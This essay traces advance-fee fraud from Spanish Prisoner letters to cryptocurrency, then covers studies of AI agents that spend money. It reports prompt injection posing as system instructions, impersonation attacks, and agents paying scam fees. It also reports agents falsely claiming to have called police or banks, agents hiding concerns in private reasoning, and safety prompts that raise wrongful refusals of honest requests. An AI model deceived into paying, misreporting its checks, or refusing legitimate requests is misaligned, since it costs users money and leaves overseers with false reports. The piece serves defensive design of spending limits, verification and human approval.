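In advance-fee fraud, a stranger promises a large sum and asks for a small payment to release it. People were falling for this long before anyone built a language model. Like Bostrom's mugger, the fraudster can promise any amount without putting up collateral. The mugger is hypothetical, but the fraud has real victims, so researchers can ask them why they paid.

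The fraud usually goes like this:

1. The stranger describes a fortune and explains why he can't reach it without help.
2. He gets the victim to do something that costs little, such as reply or make a phone call.
3. He asks for a fee that is tiny compared with the fortune.
4. When the victim has paid, he reports a new obstacle and asks for another fee.
5. He disappears when the victim runs out of money or patience. Someone may then offer, for a fee, to recover what the victim has lost.

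### From Spanish prisoners to cryptocurrency

The early version of advance-fee fraud was the Spanish Prisoner letter. *Proto-Spam* (The Appendix, 2013), a history based on British police and Foreign Office files, traces these letters to the Peninsular War in the early nineteenth century. In 1905 a London shopkeeper named Paul Webb heard from "Luis Ramos", who claimed to be dying in a Barcelona prison. Ramos said he had £37,000 in an English bank, but the receipt was in a secret drawer in his confiscated luggage. He wanted Webb to become his daughter's guardian. A supposed prison chaplain later sent Webb a will, a death certificate and a newspaper notice of Ramos's death, and only then mentioned a fee of £59. Webb, who had already received a letter meant for another target, went to the police.

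Mary Vooght of Cricklewood was less lucky. A prisoner who claimed to be related to her husband asked for £200 to send his daughter to England. She grew suspicious and wrote to a magistrate in Spain, but the reply came from the prisoner's "chaplain", who said that her letter had been passed to him, that the prisoner had died, and that he himself now needed £115. She sent it and was then asked for another £35.

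The fraudster could keep asking for money for as long as they could invent new expenses. The MIT Press Reader's *A Brief History of the Internet's Favorite Scam* lists bribes for the guards, hired guides, supplies for crossing the mountains and help for an inside man. According to Priceonomics, fraudsters in Nigeria ran similar schemes by post and fax in the 1980s. The name "419 scam" comes from the section of the Nigerian criminal code that deals with fraud. In the email version, a supposed attorney asks a foreigner to help move a fortune out of the country.

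The fee now often comes at the end of a longer fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes fake cryptocurrency platforms that show victims large profits. When the victims try to withdraw the money, which they believe is already theirs, the platform charges them "taxes and fees", and then the fraudsters vanish.

### What the frauds cost

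The FBI counts advance-fee fraud separately from fraud involving fake lotteries, sweepstakes and inheritances, although the second group often works in the same way.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance fee: complaints | 8,045 | 7,097 | 7,762 |
| Advance fee: losses | $134.5 million | $102.1 million | $155.9 million |
| Lottery, sweepstakes, inheritance: complaints | 4,168 | 3,690 | 5,623 |
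| Lottery, sweepstakes, inheritance: losses | $94.5 million | $102.2 million | $194.1 million |

Losses in the two categories together rose by 71 percent in 2025, to $350 million. The average loss per complaint was about $20,000 for advance-fee fraud and $34,500 for the other category. The $350 million is less than 2 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI that year, but the FBI files each complaint under a single type of crime. If a victim pays a withdrawal fee to a fake cryptocurrency platform, the loss probably counts as investment fraud. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost Americans $7.2 billion.

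The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million reports of fraud of every kind, with $15.9 billion in losses, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* said that actual losses are much larger because many victims never report them. Fraudsters have also changed where they look for victims. Reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

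A typical victim loses much less than the FBI's averages suggest. *Top ten scams 2025*, which draws on a different set of complaints, puts the median loss to fake prizes and sweepstakes at $950. A few people who lose their savings can greatly raise the average without affecting the median.

### Why the letters sound absurd

Most people who receive an email about a Nigerian fortune recognise it as a fraud at once. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) suggests that the absurdity helps fraudsters by deterring people who would reply, become suspicious and never pay. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, so the fraudster loses money on these people.

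Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, treats this as a problem of classification. A true positive is a person the fraudster pursues who eventually pays, and a false positive is one he pursues who does not. His expected return is

R = N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

where N is the number of people he could pursue and d is the share of them who would pay if pursued. He pursues a fraction t of those people and a fraction f of everyone else. G is his net gain from a victim, and C is what he loses on a fruitless correspondence.

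Suppose a scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 would eventually pay. He makes $2,000 from each victim, and each exchange with someone who never pays costs him $20. A believable letter draws replies from 80 of the 100 and from 1 percent of the others. An absurd letter draws replies from 40 of the 100 and from 0.02 percent of the others.

| | Victims who reply | Others who reply | Gain from victims | Cost of the others | Profit |
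|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable letter | 80 | 9,999 | $160,000 | $199,980 | −$39,980 |
| Absurd letter | 40 | 200 | $80,000 | $4,000 | $76,000 |

The absurd letter puts off half the people who would have paid, but it still makes the fraud profitable because it also puts off nearly everyone who would have wasted the scammer's time.

The rarer potential victims are, the more selective a fraudster has to be. In one of Herley's examples, a victim is worth nine times the cost of a failed attempt. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the fraudster does best by pursuing 81.8 percent of potential victims and 18.2 percent of everyone else. If only one in a hundred is, he would lose money by pursuing those same percentages, and he does best by pursuing 34 percent of potential victims and 1.3 percent of everyone else. Potential victims are a tenth as common in the second case, but he finds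 only about one twenty-fourth as many, and his profit falls by a factor of about 32.

Herley's evidence is that 51 percent of the scam emails in one online collection mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned other West African countries. This fits the model, but fraudsters who copied each other's letters would produce the same pattern. The model also allows for fraudsters who sound credible. Ramos forged documents and wrote in careful English, which makes sense for someone who approached fewer people and could not send letters for free.

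If software could handle the correspondence, C would fall and scammers would no longer have a reason to make their letters absurd. At two cents for each fruitless reply, the believable letter in the table would make about $159,800 and the absurd one about $80,000. On this model, cheap AI should make advance-fee letters more believable as well as more numerous.

### What makes people pay

*The psychology of scams* (2009) examined mass-marketed scams, including fake lotteries, prize draws and advance-fee offers. Psychologists at the University of Exeter carried out the research for the Office of Fair Trading, the UK's consumer regulator. They interviewed 25 people who had lost money, analysed 583 scam messages, collected 219 usable questionnaires from the public and posted 10,000 imitation prize-draw letters.

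The letters came in eight versions, which varied in the size of the prize, how official they looked, and whether they tried to arouse strong emotions. Half the recipients first saw a note explaining that this was research. The other half saw the imitation scam first and found the explanation only if they opened it. Everyone was asked to rate how likely they would be to respond to such an offer.

Among people who knew from the start that the scam letter was part of a study, a larger prize raised the stated intention to respond, mainly among those who had answered a scam before. Among people who read the letter before learning this, prize size had no overall effect. Their stated intention was highest when the letter had both official markings and an emotional appeal, or neither. The researchers trust this group's answers more because they are closer to how people react to a real scam. But nobody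 sent any money, and fewer than one in ten recipients returned a usable answer.

The largest difference in both groups was between people who had answered a scam before and people who had not. Earlier research by the Office of Fair Trading had found that a victim had a 30 percent chance of falling for another scam within a year, compared with about 6.5 percent for all adults. The Exeter researchers concluded that 10 to 20 percent of people are unusually open to persuasion. Modic and Lea later studied this openness in *Scam Compliance and the Psychology of Persuasion*, using a scale of susceptibility to persuasion.

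The evidence on authority and urgency comes mainly from what victims said afterwards. Several trusted the offer because of good-quality paper, a professional website or a confident voice on the telephone. One was told that the deadline had already passed but the company would make an exception for him. Another said, "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself out of it." Victims reported putting more effort into understanding the offer than non-victims did, so they were not generally careless. Some had relevant experience, such as investing in shares, which made them overconfident.

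Some people also kept paying because stopping would have wasted the money they had already sent. An agent that maximises expected utility ignores money it can't get back, but it should treat each new request as evidence. Suppose the agent thinks a promise of £10,000 has a 10 percent chance of being genuine, and it pays a £50 fee. If a fraudster would always ask for another £50, but a genuine benefactor would do so only one time in five, a second request should lower the agent's estimate to about 2 percent.

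| Request | Chance that the promise is genuine | Expected payout | Pay £50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | £1,000 | Yes |
| Second | 2.2% | £217 | Yes |
| Third | 0.44% | £44 | No |

Someone who updates in this way stops paying after losing £100, while someone who keeps believing the chance is 10 percent will pay every time. Like the mugger, the fraudster could respond by raising the promised sum, perhaps to £100,000, before the third request.

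### False belief or a long shot

Herley's filter does not show why the remaining people reply. Either credulity or fanaticism, two of the explanations for why a language model might give in, could lead someone to answer an absurd letter.

Most of the evidence suggests that victims respond because they believe the false story. When the Office of Fair Trading asked victims in its earlier survey why they had responded, 32 percent mentioned the offer's legitimate and professional appearance and 30 percent said it had caught them off guard. Only 13 percent mentioned excitement about a good deal or a prize. *Proto-Spam* likewise concludes that successful prisoner letters usually worked because the victims believed the story and felt they had an important part in it. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were being defrauded by fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78 percent of them were unaware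 of the fraud.

Some victims saw the payment as a gamble. One man sent £12 for a prize of about £5,800 "even though I know this is not going to happen", because he thought it was quite a small risk. The Exeter researchers compared this reasoning to how people think about lottery tickets.

Even this man was probably not reasoning like Bostrom's Pascal. If every pound was worth the same to him, paying £12 for a chance of £5,800 made sense only if he thought the chance was better than 1 in 483. That is about 20 trillion times the chance Pascal gave the mugger, and much too high for an unsolicited prize letter. If he thought the chance was lower, he was making a bet that a maximiser of expected value with the same estimate would have refused. He may have been paying partly for the hope. Another victim said that such a sum "gives you dreams", and paying for that doesn't involve multiplying the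 odds by the prize.

The size of the promises also suggests that fraudsters do not rely on fanaticism. If a victim multiplied probability by payoff without limit, a fraudster would always do better by promising a larger prize. But Ramos promised £37,000, and the larger prize in the Exeter experiment had no overall effect on people who saw the scam first. This is fairly weak evidence about promises of lives or happy days, because these prizes were money.

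A few victims resemble the models that comply regardless of what they believe. One had deleted the same email every other day until he decided to answer it just to see what would happen. Others half knew that the offer was a fraud and hid it from their families. One woman paid despite her own doubts and kept the payment from her husband, because she expected him to call her a "damn fool" and thought that his doubts might stop her.

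### What protects people

The simplest protection is a rule never to pay money in order to receive money. It would have saved Mary Vooght £115 without requiring her to judge whether the prisoner existed. It works equally well for someone who believes the story and someone who thinks it is worth a gamble, because it does not depend on the probability or the prize. It may occasionally block a genuine deal, such as a loan with an application fee. To stop newer frauds, the rule also has to cover "taxes" on money that a website shows as already yours.

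Checking the story helps only if the fraudster does not control the channel used to check it. Vooght tried to check with a magistrate, but the fraudsters intercepted her letter. *Proto-Spam* suggests that they may have worked for the post office. A century later, one of the Exeter interviewees felt reassured by a website the fraudsters had told him to visit. The FBI describes a check that worked. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had frozen that account after an earlier fraud, so it asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions. These were false, and the sending bank recalled the money. This fraud used fake payment instructions, but the same check would work on an advance fee.

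A compulsory delay would remove the fraudster's deadline and give the victim time to think, as the man who regretted his haste recognised. Requiring a second person's approval would involve someone who isn't hoping for the prize. The only evidence for either measure is what victims told interviewers, but it suggests that the approval should also be compulsory, because people about to pay a fraudster often avoid asking for advice.

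There are figures for two measures that come later in the fraud:

- **Freezing transfers.** In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze the money in 3,900 cases of fraud. They froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at risk, or 58 percent. For victims aged 60 and over, the figure was about 50 percent. The total is equal to only about 4 percent of the year's reported losses to online fraud, and most of the cases were not advance-fee frauds.
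- **Telling victims.** The FBI estimates that contacting the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency fraud saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. It stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings. The estimate depends on how much the victims would otherwise have sent, and there was no comparison group.

The second result is what we would expect if most victims hold a false belief. For victims who see the fee as a gamble, the Office of Fair Trading recommends a different message, that nobody ever wins against a scammer. That message would work on the man with the £12, whose bet made sense only if he had at least a 1 in 483 chance of winning.

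Herley suggests attacking the fraudster's profits instead. Scam-baiters already pretend to be interested to waste fraudsters' time, which adds false positives and makes real victims harder to find. In his model, when victims are already rare, making them ten times rarer among those who seem promising can cut the number the fraudster finds by a factor of 1,000. In the earlier example, 3,800 fake replies to the absurd letter, each costing the fraudster $20, would wipe out the $76,000 profit.

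## Rules that protect AI agents from claims of vast stakes

A rule never to pay money to receive money protects people whether or not they believe the stranger's story. AI agents need rules of this kind now that they can spend money. In December 2026 OpenAI extended its Dots assistants from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts its user connects. Anyone who can get such an agent to read an email or a web page can make it an offer like the mugger's.

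### Agents that met false claims

Early research only asked models what they would do. *Can LLMs be Scammed?* (2024) described scams to three models and counted how often they answered yes. Persuasion tactics raised the count, especially attempts to make the scammer seem likeable. Mentioning scams in the prompt lowered the count for all three.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) gave agents simulated money. Some agents shopped for customers, while others represented restaurants or building contractors. Dishonest businesses put invented awards, fake reviews or scare stories about their rivals into their descriptions, and some added text that posed as a system instruction. The harshest version claimed there was an emergency, with a disease outbreak at one rival and a fraud investigation at others. These tactics barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models often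 sent every payment to the business that had planted the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the awards and reviews but sometimes gave way to the emergency version. The emergency version combined a frightening claim with a command, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Staff tried to exploit it, and talked the first version into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A newer model with better tools largely stopped losing money, but it still believed unsupported claims. During a vote on a name for the shop's AI manager, one employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence and later announced that Mihir was the new chief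 executive. Anthropic suspects that many such failures came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters who also tested the shop talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its other stock.

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 real scam websites and sent agents to run ordinary errands on them, such as booking a rental or applying for a loan. Every site displayed a clear warning sign before the agent could make the final payment or hand over the data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna still went ahead on 11 percent of the sites, and agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on 35 percent, with four other models in between. On advance-fee fraud sites, the rates ranged from 10 to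 27 percent.

False emergencies did more damage. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had an AI attacker impersonate relatives, coworkers and officials in 320 scenarios, half in Chinese and half in English. In one, the attacker poses as the user's mother, writes that his father is in hospital and asks the agent for money. Attacks in Chinese succeeded 16.9 percent of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3 percent against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-6 was not tested in English, where attacks on the other ten models succeeded between 38.8 and 94.4 percent of the time.

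The strongest models do well against simpler kinds of cheating. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave twelve models small budgets of real digital currency to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of 80 tasks, but nine of the twelve models fell for at least one trick. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again 52 times out of 108.

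None of these trials used stakes close to the mugger's, but they help explain why agents give in. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models outright whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 95 percent of the sites that had deceived them. That question invites suspicion, however, so the models may have been less sceptical while they were working. In 45 percent of the cases where an agent went ahead, it had already named a specific risk. One agent paid 200 roubles to withdraw a bonus of 100. Neither complete trust in the website nor a willingness to gamble on unlikely prizes would justify that payment, because the fee was larger than the bonus. The agent seems to have paid out of learned compliance, because the fee was the next step in its task.

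### Checking before paying

An agent can check a story independently before acting on it. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), which adds forged images and websites to attacks like those in *SEA*, describes an impersonator who wanted an agent to pay for a family trip. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 Flash called the user's real spouse, who denied the story, and the agent paid nothing. In a harder version, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol paid a simulated $2,400 without calling the concierge who had supposedly made the booking.

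Agents rarely check claims unless they are required to. The eleven models that He and colleagues tested verified about 14.5 percent of the claims they could have checked, and the most diligent verified 31.6 percent. Wu and colleagues told two models that they could consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 attempts. Anthropic had more success when it required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and it counts this among its most useful changes. The shop's prices rose and its customers waited longer, but the quotes became realistic.

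Training can also build the habit of checking. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against an attacker that kept improving, rewarding the model for checking and penalising it for dangerous actions. This reduced the success rate of attacks in Chinese from 84.3 percent to 38.8 percent. In separate tests, the trained model verified and completed 77.5 percent of honest requests, compared with less than 28 percent for most models.

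The payment system should look for a record of the check instead of relying on the model's report of it. Several models in these tests produced false reports of having called the police or a bank. A prompt urging one of them, GLM-5, to be careful reduced the success rate of attacks from 61.8 to 36.9 percent, but such false reports rose from 187 to 221.

Some checks need no judgement about anyone's honesty. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, 79 percent of the successful tricks were repeat charges or prices above the seller's own list. A program that compares each bill with past receipts and the price list would catch both. (The three work for BlockRun, the company that runs the gateway through which the tests reached the models.)

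The agent should use contact details it had before the conversation began, so that the stranger can't control the answer. It also needs a rule for when nobody answers, such as withholding payment until someone independent confirms the claim. In the family-trip scenario, another agent on GPT-5.6 Sol, this time with a safety prompt, called the spouse, got no answer and did not pay. Under the same rule, an agent would not pay the Operator of the Seventh Dimension, because nobody independent can vouch for him. The rule will also delay payment to an honest person whose relatives don't answer the phone.

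### Limits that no argument can raise

A spending limit caps how much money an agent can send without changing its beliefs or calculations. Suppose a user gives an agent access to $50 a month. Even if a mugger convinces it that 10^12 lives depend on its sending everything the user owns, it can send him at most $50 that month.

The payment system must enforce the spending limit, so that nothing the model reads can change it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded on behalf of staff, one agent reported that its human had allowed it to buy itself a present for under $5, and offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The agent kept to its limit, but nobody was trying to argue it into spending more. Wu and colleagues found that deceived agents sometimes treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees, on the grounds that the total was still within budget. A useful limit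 therefore also restricts whom the agent may pay and for what.

Permissions matter even for an agent whose beliefs are accurate. Boots (2026) found in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* that an agent can report the evidence correctly and still request an action its user never authorised, which better fact-checking would not prevent.

Spending limits make agents less flexible. An agent limited to $50 cannot book a $300 flight when the fare drops overnight, so users will be tempted to set the limit high, which lets a thief steal more. In the *SEA* scenarios where the agent had a large daily allowance of its own, 69.4 percent of the losses came from that allowance rather than the user's accounts. The provider also needs to limit how much all copies of the agent together can send to one new recipient. If a million users each allow $50 a month and one false story works on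 every copy, the loss is $50 million.

### Approval by a person

Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay for anything itself, so a human had to make every purchase. *Magentic Marketplace* recommends that people keep control of high-stakes transactions and give agents more freedom as they prove reliable. Human approval stops the attack at the last step and brings in someone the mugger has not been talking to.

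A second AI is a poor supervisor if it shares the first one's weaknesses. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, built on the same model. Cash rejected over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

The person also needs to see more than the agent's summary. Wu and colleagues found 220 cases in which an agent noticed something wrong with a website and paid anyway. In 164 of them, the concern appeared only in the model's private reasoning, so someone approving the payment from its messages would have seen a routine purchase. The request for approval should come from the payment system and state the recipient, the amount and any terms the user did not ask for.

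Approval takes time, and a person who has to approve every routine purchase may stop reading the requests. An agent that asks only about new recipients, unusual fees and larger sums would send fewer of them. The person can also be deceived, as the victims of advance-fee fraud were.

### Treating the appeal as evidence

An agent can also take the manner of a request as a sign of who sent it. Suppose that half of the strangers who ask an agent for money are honest. Half of the frauds say that lives are at stake and there is no time to check, but only 1 in 100 honest strangers does. By Bayes's rule, the chance that someone who talks like this is honest is

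(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2 percent

The drop from 50 percent to 2 percent depends on where the agent works. If it answers messages for a disaster charity, perhaps one honest request in five is urgent, and the same calculation gives 29 percent. An agent that learned how suspicious to be while working for an online shop would treat people who message the charity unfairly.

A reminder to be suspicious can protect agents from scams with little effect on their honest tasks. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying. Across three models, the share of scams that succeeded fell by 24 percentage points, while the share of tasks completed on honest websites fell by 3. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed almost nothing, which suggests that they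 fell for scams because they weren't suspicious enough, rather than because they didn't take the payments seriously.

In larger tests by He and colleagues, a safety prompt cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18.1 to 0.6 percent in Chinese and from 43.1 to 16.3 percent in English. But it also raised the share of honest requests that the model wrongly refused from 45 to 55 percent. When the attacker also planted commands in its messages, the success rate in Chinese against Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35 to 15.6 percent, seemingly because the obvious manipulation made the model more cautious. Designers cannot count on this reaction, because the rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1 to 68.8 percent.

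### Rules that hold against a good argument

Suspicion is a matter of degree, so a clever story may still overcome it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, therefore includes a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone to build weapons capable of mass casualties. If Claude meets a seemingly compelling argument for breaking one, it should "stay firm". It may grant that the argument is interesting and still decline. The constraints restrict what Claude does and do not require it to prevent such things everywhere, so it can always obey all of them by refusing. If a mugger says that a billion people will die unless Claude helps him build a weapon, Claude can refuse without breaking any constraint.

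OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. A lower-ranked message must not change how the model interprets higher-ranked principles. The arguments it lists as ones that should fail include a moral appeal much like the mugger's: "if you don't do this, 1000s of people will die".

These passages protect the rules the companies care about most. A $5 donation to a stranger breaks no hard constraint, and a user may well want an agent that donates. The constitution advises scepticism towards appeals to urgency or special authority, but it leaves the decision to the model's judgement. An owner who wants more certainty has to add a narrower rule, such as never paying a recipient whom the user has not named. This rule is easy to state and to enforce in software, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the stranger's extraordinary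 claim is true.

### When the emergency is real

The main objection to all these defences is that an agent that ignores claimed stakes will one day ignore a real emergency. How often this happens depends on how common real emergencies are among the appeals the agent receives and how well it can check each appeal.

Suppose a company's agents receive 10,000 urgent appeals a year, each for $500, and 1 in 100 is genuine. A check, such as calling a number already on file, confirms 95 percent of genuine appeals and mistakenly confirms 1 percent of false ones.

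| Rule | Genuine appeals paid | Genuine appeals refused | False appeals paid | Total spent per genuine appeal paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | $50,000 |
| Pay after one successful check | 95 | 5 | 99 | $1,021 |
| Pay after two independent checks | 90 | 10 | 1 | $505 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 100 | 0 | – |

A single check removes 99 percent of the false appeals but also turns away five people who needed help. Slightly more than half of the appeals that pass it are still false, because false appeals were much more common to begin with. Adding a second check saves about $49,000 and turns away about five more genuine callers. This is worthwhile if refusing a genuine appeal does less than about $10,000 worth of harm, but not if it leads to someone's death. The company might therefore prefer one check for medical emergencies and two for everything else.

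Whether the agents should refuse every appeal depends on the base rate of genuine ones. Refusing everyone looks sensible if only one appeal in a million is genuine, because the agents will then spend over $5 million for each genuine appeal they pay after one check. It would be cruel if half were genuine, as they might be among messages from a user's own family.

The error rates assumed in the table are optimistic, because neither of two tested models achieved both. The model that He and colleagues trained wrongly refused only 5 percent of honest requests, but attackers still succeeded against it in 38.8 percent of the Chinese scenarios. With its safety prompt, GPT-5.4 reduced attackers' success to 0.6 percent in the Chinese scenarios but refused more than half of the honest requests.

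An agent that refuses to pay can also still help in other ways. If it cannot confirm a story about a sick parent, it can alert its user, and if it hears of a plague, it can pass the report to a health authority. These steps do little harm if the story is false, and if it is true they bring in people who can do far more than $500 could. The objection applies fully only where nobody else can help and there is no time to ask. Such cases are possible, and an agent with firm limits will get them wrong. But fraudsters will describe every case that way, so an exception would let in most of the fraud that the rule was meant to stop.

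An agent with unbounded utility would still pay if the claimed stakes were large enough. Its owner therefore has to impose the rule from outside, knowing that the rule will sometimes conflict with the agent's own expected-utility calculations.

### Defences and the causes of giving in

A check can inform an agent's decision or block an action until the check is passed, and whom it protects depends on which of these it does. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 10^-9 to the claim that its $5 will save 10^12 lives, so that it expects to save 1,000. A check with the error rates above fails to confirm the claim, which makes the claim about twenty times less likely. The agent now expects to save 50 lives, which is still a bargain at $5, so it still chooses to pay. If the payment system refuses to send money without a confirmation, the same failed check stops the payment.

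| Defence | Credulity | Fanaticism | Learned compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a check, left to the agent to weigh | Works | Fails if the claim is large enough | Unreliable |
| Payment blocked until a check succeeds | Works | Works | Works |
| Limit on spending and recipients | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss |
| Approval by a person | Works unless the person is deceived | Works | Works |
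| Warning about manipulation | Works | Fails if the claim is large enough | Often helps |
| Firm rule trained into the model | Works if the training holds | Works if the rule overrides the calculation | Works if the training holds |
| Ceiling on utility or threshold on probability | Little help | Works if set well | No help |

The entries for fanaticism are based only on the arithmetic, because nobody has yet tested these defences on an agent known to be fanatical. Some evidence supports the entries for learned compliance. The one-sentence warning helped models that could already recognise most of the scams when asked, so it probably worked by prompting them to use what they knew.

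Defences that depend on the agent's reasoning are easier to implement and more flexible, and they let the agent distinguish a genuine case of a sick parent from a fraud. But to choose one that works, the owner has to know why the agent gives in. A ceiling on utility would save Bostrom's Pascal, but it would not have helped the agent that paid 200 roubles to collect 100. A payment system that checked with the user before paying any fee missing from the original request would have stopped that payment, whatever the agent's reasoning.
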